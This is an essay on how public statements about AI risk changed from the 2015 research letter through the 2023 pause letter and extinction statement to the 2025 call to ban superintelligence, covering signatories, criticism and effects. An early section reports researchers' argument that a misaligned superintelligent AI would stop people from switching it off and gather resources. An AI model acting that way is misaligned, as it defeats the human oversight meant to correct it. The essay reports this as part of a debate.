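# From the 2023 pause letter to the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence: how public demands about AI risk changed

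## What the statements ask for and how their demands can be compared

Between March 2023 and October 2025, scientists, business leaders and public figures signed a series of public statements about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In the first, the pause letter of March 2023, they asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Two months later, signatories of the extinction statement declared in a single sentence that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October 2025, another coalition, including some earlier signatories, called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

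Three American nonprofits appear throughout. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, has worked on large-scale risks from new technology since 2014. It organised both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco group led by Dan Hendrycks, published the extinction statement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is older than either, and its researchers have argued for some of the strictest limits on AI.

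The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and describes building it as the stated goal of many leading AI companies. A program that beats every chess player falls far short of this definition. So does artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) use for systems competitive with the best humans at almost any task. The statement gives no test for whether a system is superintelligent.

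Some researchers think such a system could kill everyone, even without malice. Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure what goals a system ends up with. These researchers argue that a very capable system with even slightly wrong goals would have reason to stop people from switching it off and to gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. People who tried to intervene would face an opponent better than they are at planning, persuasion and engineering. If AI systems also took over AI research, they might become unmanageable too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make this argument in a book, but many experts reject at least one of its steps.

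### Research in 2015, care in 2017

In the first days of January 2015, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories recommended more research on making capable AI systems robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not ask anyone to stop developing AI. An attached document listed research topics from computer security to law and economics. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice of 11 January, counted over 70 signatories among AI scientists and safety researchers. The total later passed 11,000.

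In hindsight, some of the signatories seem an unlikely group. They included Yudkowsky and Soares; all three founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory; Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory; and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. A request for research required nothing of them and might even have brought their field some grants, so both those who feared superintelligence and those who were trying to build it could sign.

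Two years later FLI gathered researchers again, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) calls the meeting a sequel to Puerto Rico. The meeting produced the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Principle 5 is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Principle 21 is that planning for catastrophic and existential risks should match their expected impact. Principle 22 is that systems that improve or copy themselves need "strict safety and control measures".

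Principle 18, that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided", comes closest to a prohibition. Principle 23 allows people to develop superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity, but not for one state or organisation. Eight years later FLI called for a ban on developing it.

Most of the Asilomar principles do not specify who must act or any penalty for failing to act. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself came to think they had not worked. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, its 2023 pause letter, quoted principle 20, on managing advanced AI with commensurate care and resources, and complained that this level of planning "is not happening".

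### Five questions to put to any demand

Two people can sign the same short statement with quite different policies in mind. Five questions help to bring out what a demand leaves open:

1. What does it restrict? It could be the training of large models, their release, one particular use, or all development beyond some level of ability.
2. Who must act: companies, one government, or many governments together?
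3. How long does the restriction last?
4. What ends it? A date might, or a safety test, or a vote, or nothing.
5. Who enforces it, and by what means?

A case from biology shows how to apply the questions. In the 1970s scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, because they worried about the hazards. The restriction covered a type of experiment. The researchers imposed it on themselves, and it ended when they agreed on safety rules at a 1975 conference, also held at Asilomar. Enforcement depended on colleagues keeping their word. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cites this in its FAQs as a precedent for pausing AI, and adds that the conference led to huge progress in biotechnology. The comparison is weakest on the fifth question, because most of the biologists worked in universities, whereas AI companies compete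 for customers and investors. FLI concedes in the same FAQs that the companies might feel pressure to carry on even if they would like a pause.

The answers also distinguish kinds of demand that newspapers tend to lump together. Mitigation means reducing a risk by any means, without requiring that the technology stop. For example, a government could double its budget for AI safety research. A pause is a temporary halt, voluntary or imposed, such as the six-month halt proposed in the pause letter. A red line forbids a specific use or behaviour while AI development in general continues. An example would be an agreement between governments that no AI system may launch nuclear weapons.

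A conditional prohibition is a ban that stays in force until stated conditions are met. The superintelligence statement calls for this kind of ban, to remain until there is broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public buy-in. Its target is narrow. In its press release, the Future of Life Institute distinguished superintelligence from AI tools, which it hopes will help solve pressing problems. A permanent ban has no conditions for ending it. Many countries, for example, forbid human cloning without setting a date or test for lifting the ban.

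These categories overlap. In a footnote to the pause letter, FLI lists human cloning and eugenics among the technologies on which society has "hit pause", though presumably nobody at FLI wanted eugenics to resume. A conditional prohibition becomes permanent if its conditions are never met, and the superintelligence statement does not specify who would declare a scientific consensus or how broad it would have to be.

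### The statements in order

- 22 March 2023: the pause letter. FLI called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. This is the date printed on the letter; Fortune (2023) reported it on 29 March, with more than 1,100 signatories.
- March 2023: an essay by Yudkowsky in *TIME* magazine, calling for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs.
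- 30 May 2023: the extinction statement, under the title Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*.
- September 2025: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares.
- September 2025: a call for governments to agree on international red lines for AI.
- 22 October 2025: the superintelligence statement. FLI's own index of letters has it a month earlier, but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms the October launch.
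- 28 July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a later statement by employees of the leading AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development without prohibiting it. They did not ask for a slowdown to begin. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the count a day later.

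Two campaign groups, PauseAI and ControlAI, pressed demands of their own alongside these.

The demands varied in strength over the period rather than growing steadily stronger. The pause letter specified an activity to stop, the companies that should stop it and a minimum length of time, and it called for a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The extinction statement, published ten weeks later, had none of these. Its 22 words described the danger more bluntly, placing the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not say what anybody should do about it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) could therefore list among the supporters Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies would have been subject to a pause. One of the most severe demands of the whole period, in Yudkowsky's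 essay, dates from the first month.

### What an open letter can and cannot do

A letter can lead to funding. On 15 January 2015, days after the research letter appeared, Elon Musk announced a $10 million gift for research grants to carry out its recommendations, as the campaign Stop Killer Robots reported at the time. It is hard to say how far the letter caused the gift, because Musk had attended the Puerto Rico conference and was a signatory.

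The organisers of the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement said in almost the same words that they also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared their concern. Philosophers and game theorists use the term in a precise sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else does. This is mutual knowledge. The fact becomes common knowledge when one student mentions it aloud. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but now they all know that the others know, and so on without end.

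The Center for AI Safety introduced its 2023 extinction statement by remarking that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. A researcher who fears extinction but expects colleagues to laugh will probably keep quiet. If the colleagues reason the same way, nobody in the department speaks up, even if half of them share the fear. A public list with famous names can break that silence. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed the statement, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, saying it would help establish common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate.

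Coordination is harder than breaking a silence, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two cases. Spouses who lose each other in a department store want the same thing, so it is enough that each knows where the other will look. David Hume's two farmers each need help with the harvest, but their crops ripen at different times, and whoever gets help first has nothing to gain by returning it. Both foresee this, so neither helps and corn rots in both fields, even though they understand each other perfectly. AI companies in a race look more like the farmers, because each may prefer that all slow down but gains if only the others do. A letter can establish that they would all like to slow down, but it provides no way to punish a company that carries on, which is why the fifth question, about enforcement, matters so much.

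A list of signatures also doesn't measure expert opinion, because it leaves out everyone who read the text and declined or who never saw it. Ioannidis (2020), in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era*, objected to using the number of signatories to settle scientific truth. Measuring opinion takes much more work. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, invited 20,085 scientists in 12 countries to respond to the statement that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes covid-19, using a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Of the 6,807 who answered, 93.2% agreed. A petition with the same wording could have gathered thousands of names without showing that about 7% did not agree.

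Lists of signatories also need checking, because FLI admitted that people had maliciously added false signatures to the pause letter after it leaked ahead of its planned release.

A genuine signature also does not always mean that the signatory agreed with the whole text. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories of the pause letter, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's most apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The interviews show that some prominent signatories wanted something other than what the letter requested. Struckman and Kupiec stress that their sample is small and self-selected, so we cannot tell from it how common such views were among the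 thousands who signed.

They mostly wanted attention from developers, regulators and the public. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought that regulators, not a thousand signatures, would make a difference. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would give companies a reason they could cite for being cautious. He believed it had slowed them a little but admitted there was no way to know.

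## The six-month pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the pause letter the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. According to FLI's FAQs, its staff wrote the text after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories first saw the letter when FLI asked them to sign.

### What FLI asked for

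The Future of Life Institute's letter argued that AI laboratories were racing to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control, and that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to take such risks. It also cited OpenAI, which had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the leading developers to limit how fast their computing power grew. The letter replied: "We agree. That point is now."

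The proposed pause covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Companies could go on selling GPT-4, improving it and doing other research. FLI did not define "more powerful". In the FAQs, it suggested using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for power and applying the pause above some threshold, but it gave no figure. OpenAI had not published the technical details of GPT-4, as FLI complained that week, so outsiders could not have known exactly where the threshold was.

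FLI wanted the companies to act first, with a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", which it took to be a very small group. If they could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. FLI did not specify which governments should act or how long they should wait. It also did not specify how anyone would check compliance, so the pause would at first have relied on the companies' word.

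The letter called for a pause of at least six months. In that time, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote cites as legal precedent an international principle that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk", which is a much easier standard to meet. Developers were also to help policymakers set up new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for AI-generated content, auditing, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. FLI conceded in the FAQs that all this would take longer than six months.

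It is less clear what would have ended the pause. The letter asked for six months, but it also said, in bold type, that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the dangers manageable, a condition with no end date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, thought this burden of proof was not far from a de facto ban. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* predicted that as the six months ran out, some people would demand an extension, others a full restart and others new rules. Taken literally, the condition in bold was already close to the conditional prohibition of 2025.

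### Who signed, and who did not

The best-known signatories were Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) also named the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed, but nobody from OpenAI did. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too little.

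Some famous supporters hedged immediately. Mostaque tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Musk's support drew suspicion because he had helped found OpenAI and then fallen out with it, and because his foundation was a major donor to FLI. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that it was "not about one company" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

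The public list of signatures at first lagged far behind the number of people who had signed, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had stopped adding names while its staff checked them. The list showed just over 1,100 names on 29 March, and Reuters counted more than 1,800 two days later. In a newsletter of 31 March, FLI reported that over 30,000 people had already signed, so most of the list's later growth came from clearing the backlog. FLI's page for the letter now shows 31,810, which suggests that few people signed after the first week, though FLI may also have removed false entries. Struckman and Kupiec's figure of 50,000 within two months does not fit FLI's own counts.

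The list of signatures included some embarrassing fakes. Gorrell, in *Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, reported that Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared near the top before the press embargo ended, so Altman seemed to be calling for a halt to his own company's next model. Anthony Aguirre of FLI replied that both signatures were fake and that FLI had tightened its checks. Altman's name then appeared again, followed by the rapper Ja Rule's. Other pranksters signed as Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun. Several people working in AI told Gorrell that they did not trust any of the list. FLI has since vouched for the names at the top, which makes the famous signatures much more reliable than the total count.

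### What the early signatories wanted

Struckman and Kupiec's interviews are the best evidence of what people meant by signing, but they come from a student paper that was written for an MIT course and not peer reviewed. The two students emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, then nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, hoping that people there would answer a message from an MIT address. This skewed an already small sample towards MIT. Those who replied could talk for half an hour or fill in a form.

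Few of these people had expected a pause, and they disagreed about whether they wanted one. Reiner, the neuroethicist, thought stepping back for a while would be wise. James Koppel, a software researcher who feared extinction, went well beyond the letter and thought nobody could safely develop a system more powerful than GPT-4. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want OpenAI to stop its work. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong but signed because he expected the letter to have public impact, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it.

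Struckman and Kupiec found unease about the speed of AI development throughout their interviews. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, compared AI companies unfavourably with civil engineers, who do not put up a new kind of bridge and let the public try it. Most of the interviewees mentioned job losses. Others worried about propaganda, phishing emails, cloned voices in fake kidnapping calls, people growing attached to chatbots, badly paid workers who label data, and the power of a few companies. Most of these harms had already begun or seemed close.

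### The objections and the replies

Many critics thought a pause could not be enforced. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI company, called the proposal "a terrible idea" because only governments could implement it, and they would be halting technologies they did not understand. Brookings examined how the United States might enforce a pause and found no federal or state body with clear authority to stop the training of AI models. The Federal Trade Commission exists partly to protect competition, but enforcing a pause would have meant making competitors stop and restart together. Companies might also have claimed a First Amendment right to train on data they had lawfully acquired. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, which is rare and has few uses, but data and computing power are easy to get and have many legitimate uses. Brookings concluded that the government would almost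 never detect a violation without a whistleblower.

Tegmark answered the point about detection in an interview with Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He said the largest models need specialised chips, which few companies make, in huge halls that use so much power they can be seen from space. Governments could require the chip sellers to know their biggest customers. This is a good reply about the hardware, and in 2023 only a handful of companies could have trained anything beyond GPT-4. But an inspector cannot tell what the chips are doing just by seeing a data centre. In February 2023 Morgan Stanley analysts used Nvidia's sales figures to argue that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, which Altman denied in April, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). Tegmark also expected that developers would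 eventually need far less hardware to match GPT-4, which would make a limit on computing power harder to enforce each year.

Others feared that a pause would help rivals. The technology investor Daniel Petre, quoted in Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023), asked whether anyone really thought the Chinese or the Russians would stop. FLI replied that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody would win by building a system they could not control. Tegmark added that the Chinese government had cracked down harder on its technology companies than the American government had, and would not want one of them to build a superintelligence that could overthrow it.

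FLI's reply about catching up is plausible, but if six months is too short for a rival to gain much, it is probably also too short for governments to build new institutions, as FLI admitted. A longer pause might achieve more but would give rivals more time. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* treats this as a problem of timing, because safety researchers learn more from studying more advanced systems. If the world gets only one six-month pause, it should probably come just before somebody builds dangerous AI.

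In 2023, Mowshowitz also doubted that the pause would slow progress much, because OpenAI could keep gathering data and refining its methods, then train a better GPT-5 six months later. He still supported the pause as a rehearsal, since companies that had stopped together once, when little was at stake, might find it easier to do so again. On this view, the pause would have done little harm to American industry but provided little direct protection.

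A third group of critics objected to FLI's choice of which dangers to emphasise. The first work cited in the letter is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that criticised the rush to build ever larger language models without considering the risks. Four of its authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, publicly rejected FLI's use of it. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They held that the harms were already happening and came from the people and companies deploying these systems. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a notice from Gebru's research institute, they asked regulators to concentrate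 on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain, because exaggerating what their models could do is a kind of advertising. He also thought it would encourage them to keep outside researchers from accessing their models.

FLI denied that it had to choose between present harms and future risks. Its FAQs list discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and environmental damage among harms that "merit work to solve". Tegmark told Reuters that citing a paper for one sentence did not mean its authors endorsed the letter. The letter itself mentioned propaganda and job losses as well as the loss of control over civilisation. Mowshowitz had the opposite objection, that it combined these worries when they need different remedies.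 The interviews suggest that the critics had more in common with the signatories than with the drafters, because many signatories were also thinking about present harms. They disagreed about the remedy. A ban on training larger models would do nothing for an underpaid worker labelling data for GPT-4, and rules on labour and transparency would not help much if the next model were uncontrollable. FLI and the Stochastic Parrots authors disagreed about how dangerous the next models would be, and so about which remedy mattered more.

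Speaking by video to an audience at MIT on 13 April, Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He agreed with parts of its argument and pointed out that OpenAI had studied GPT-4 for more than six months between training and release, according to Business Insider. His more substantial objection was that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter "totally left out". He probably meant plugins, which connected the model to the internet and other software. Gebru also thought it odd to worry about models beyond GPT-4 while ignoring the problems of GPT-4 itself.

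The criticism has some force, since a threshold on training misses dangers that come from how people use a finished model. It is also a little convenient for Altman. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that in May he signed the extinction statement, which hardly had more nuance. But researchers with no commercial stake had similar doubts. One specialist in interpreting language models told Shani Murray of UC Irvine that he had not signed because the letter did not describe concrete dangers or offer actionable plans.

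### What came of it

No laboratory announced a pause. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up, investing vast sums in the infrastructure to train larger models.

Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and in May he told the US Senate that it had no plans to start within the next six months. If that was accurate, the company most obviously affected by the letter did not intend to begin its next major model until at least November, after FLI's minimum period would have ended. But nobody outside OpenAI could verify the claim, and there is no sign that the letter caused the delay. Altman made no commitment to FLI and attributed the delay to work that had to be done first. Google, meanwhile, was preparing its Gemini model for release later that year.

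FLI's leaders later described their aim differently. When the six months ran out, Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal had been to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down, because many were anxious but afraid of looking like Luddites. This fits what the early signatories had told Struckman and Kupiec in the spring, before anyone knew the outcome, though it could also be a convenient thing to say about a demand that had failed. Aguirre told Axios that a British summit on AI safety planned for November was now the best hope of slowing AI down.

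The letter did rather well by this looser standard. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* judged in September 2023 that it had "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". Voters were telling pollsters they were worried, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies, and regulators from Europe to China were hurrying to finish their rules. Aguirre's later list includes President Biden's executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the British summit, and the European Union's AI Act.

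It is very hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The AI Act was already in preparation before March 2023, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have alarmed many people even without the letter. The most direct effect on record is modest. FLI reported in its FAQs that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, had used the letter to press its member states to make faster progress on AI ethics.

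The letter also had drawbacks. Reid Hoffman, an investor and co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that its authors had been "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Supporters had worried about something similar from the start. *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) shared the text on a forum popular with people concerned about AI risk. One commenter there welcomed it for opening up the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose without seeming extreme, but reported that others feared it would look like crying wolf.

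Mowshowitz declined to sign the letter in 2023 but was glad that it existed. In October 2025, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he called that reaction a mistake. He wrote that opponents had for years used the letter as "a club" against anyone who suggested that advanced AI might be dangerous, by claiming that such people must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now, which was usually untrue. He believed the letter had also weakened the extinction statement, which he thought was much better.

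Axios and Mowshowitz could both be right. The letter may have made it easier for politicians and the public to voice fears about AI, while making life harder for specialists who shared those fears but had never wanted to stop at GPT-4. Neither judgement is based on measurement. Mowshowitz had watched the argument for two more years, but he also belonged to a side that had been mocked.

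## The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble is more than twice as long as the statement.

### What a signatory agreed to

Taken literally, the statement committed its signatories to the view that AI might cause human extinction and that people could make this less likely. It gives no probability, so someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both sign. "From AI" could refer to a system that escapes human control or to a person who uses one to make a weapon. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a reply published the same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) called the phrase ambiguous but thought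 it implied a rogue machine. "Global priority" is a stronger term, because priorities compete for money and attention, but the statement doesn't specify what should get less of them.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war caused the most confusion, because it could mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war or only that it belongs on the same list of risks. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but a few days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI was "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and the alarmed headlines surprised him. His reading is hard to reconcile with the words "risk of extinction". But the Center for AI Safety had contributed to the headlines by titling its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale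 with Nuclear War", a claim about the size of the risk that was not in the signed statement.

The statement answers almost none of the five questions for comparing demands. It calls only for mitigation and restricts nothing, so there is no duration, end condition or enforcement to specify. The word "global" suggests that many governments should be involved, but the statement gives no task to any government or company.

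Supporters of very different policies could therefore all say that they were mitigating the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, thought people should go on developing AI but put "comparable resources" into making it safe (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). Altman supported government licences for the makers of the most advanced models. The machine learning professor David Krueger has since told a Canadian parliamentary committee that one simple way to stop superintelligence would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

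### Why it was so short

The idea came from Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, who proposed a single sentence because it could win broader agreement than a longer letter. He told the Canadian committee that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers who raised it feared for their careers.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, had similar reasons for leaving out policies. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that he did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because such a list "dilutes the message". He also told Fortune that people "might object to small details" in a longer text, which had just happened with the pause letter.

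CAIS first shared the sentence with a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached several of the major AI laboratories, where some employees signed it. Hendrycks described the result to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were just "a handful of doomers", and CAIS hoped to make it common knowledge that the concern was more widespread. Hendrycks also hoped the statement would inspire more thought about policy to address the risk.

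Fortune's David Meyer suspected that the statement's lack of detail was a big part of its attraction for AI executives, who could advertise the power of their technology without limiting their own options. He was probably right, at least, that signing left their options open, so their signatures are weaker evidence of what they would accept than signatures on the pause letter would have been.

### Who signed at release

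More than 350 people had signed by the day of release. They included the heads of three leading AI companies, Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety also highlighted the signatures of Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI; professors from Chinese universities; and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. The center's staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so the list was much more reliable at release than FLI's had been.

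The environmentalist Bill McKibben also signed, although the sentence does not mention climate change. He told Fortune that after watching the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, he was always hopeful that people might deal with one of these challenges in time.

Musk and Wozniak, the two most famous names on the pause letter, did not sign the statement. Musk had warned about AI for years, so he probably did not object to the content, and CAIS may not have asked him. The absence of Meta's leaders is easier to explain, since Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, thought the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). LeCun had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

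Altman had criticised the pause letter, but the new statement contained no demand that his company stop anything. Hinton was still working for Google in March, and Fortune noted that he had avoided criticising any company while he was there. By early May he had left and was speaking freely, but he still called a pause "utterly unrealistic", telling CNN that China would not stop if the United States did. His job therefore can't fully explain why he didn't sign the pause letter, and he would probably have refused even if he had already left Google.

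Hassabis later explained in interviews for *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) why he had objected to the pause letter. He thought a pause would need the whole world to take part, including China, and that nobody could monitor it. He also thought a pause could make things worse. If AI research stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, a gifted programmer at home might end up with the computing power of a data centre, and the race would then be among strangers instead of a few companies that knew each other. This is a serious argument against a long moratorium, but a much weaker one against a six-month pause.

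Hassabis also hesitated over the extinction statement, and would have liked to add a sentence about the benefits of AI. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the view, which he associated with LeCun, that there was no risk. He told Mallaby that the statement had worked, since anyone who cited LeCun to dismiss the subject could now be shown a list of equally serious people who had signed.

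### Publicity and power

Many journalists were suspicious of executives who warned of extinction while building the technology. In March the columnist Brian Merchant had argued that warnings of an AI apocalypse were useful marketing for someone like Altman. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) repeated his remark in reporting on the statement. It also quoted the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who called CAIS's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was linked to the executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then had a say in the laws governments wrote. CAIS did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about its funders.

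The statement is hard to dismiss as mere advertising. If talk of extinction were simply good marketing, more of the industry should have joined in, but Meta's leaders, who were also selling AI, did not sign. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told *Wired* that June that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving, even though his chief technology officer had signed. The list also included over a hundred professors of AI, most of whom had no product to promote, though their presence doesn't prove that the executives were sincere.

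Lazar and colleagues made a better argument, which does not depend on anyone's sincerity. They wrote that the greatest risks from technology have so far come from the people who control it and use it to accumulate wealth and power. The executives on the list wanted to "both profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters". They were in the best position to gain wealth and power from the technology, and the regulations they proposed would strengthen that position.

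This applies more to Altman's other proposals than to the sentence. A large company can afford a licence more easily than a new competitor can, so licensing might well protect OpenAI. The sentence doesn't propose licensing. But because CAIS left the policies open, the people with the easiest access to governments could supply them, and they had already begun. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden that month, and a week before the release Altman and two colleagues had published a plan that included an international agency for AI, modelled on the one for nuclear energy.

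### The claim that extinction distracts from present harms

Lazar and colleagues also suspected that most signatories thought uncontrollable AI was still some way off and would require an unpredictable scientific advance. If so, they argued, harms that had already begun were more urgent, including growing inequality and the use of AI by governments and companies to undermine freedom. They added that malicious or reckless people using AI would become dangerous much earlier than a rogue AI.

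Others said the same more bluntly. Emily Bender, a researcher who had disowned the pause letter, tweeted that people should worry about real harms done in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* examines. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), said much of the discussion was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis".

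Hendrycks denied that anyone had to choose between the two kinds of harm, saying that societies can manage several risks at once. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported his view that ignoring either would be reckless. In the press release, he responded to the point about urgency by comparing AI to pandemics, which the public was not thinking about before covid-19, and said it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. This seems right, because a danger ten years away can be urgent if preparing for it takes ten years. But officials have limited time, and Hendrycks did not show that they would spend it on both kinds of harm.

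In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim on the public in three online experiments run in 2024. The 10,800 participants were mostly Americans, with 1,500 people from Britain in the second experiment. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

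The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms stayed the same or rose slightly. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the difference was small and in the opposite direction. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction.

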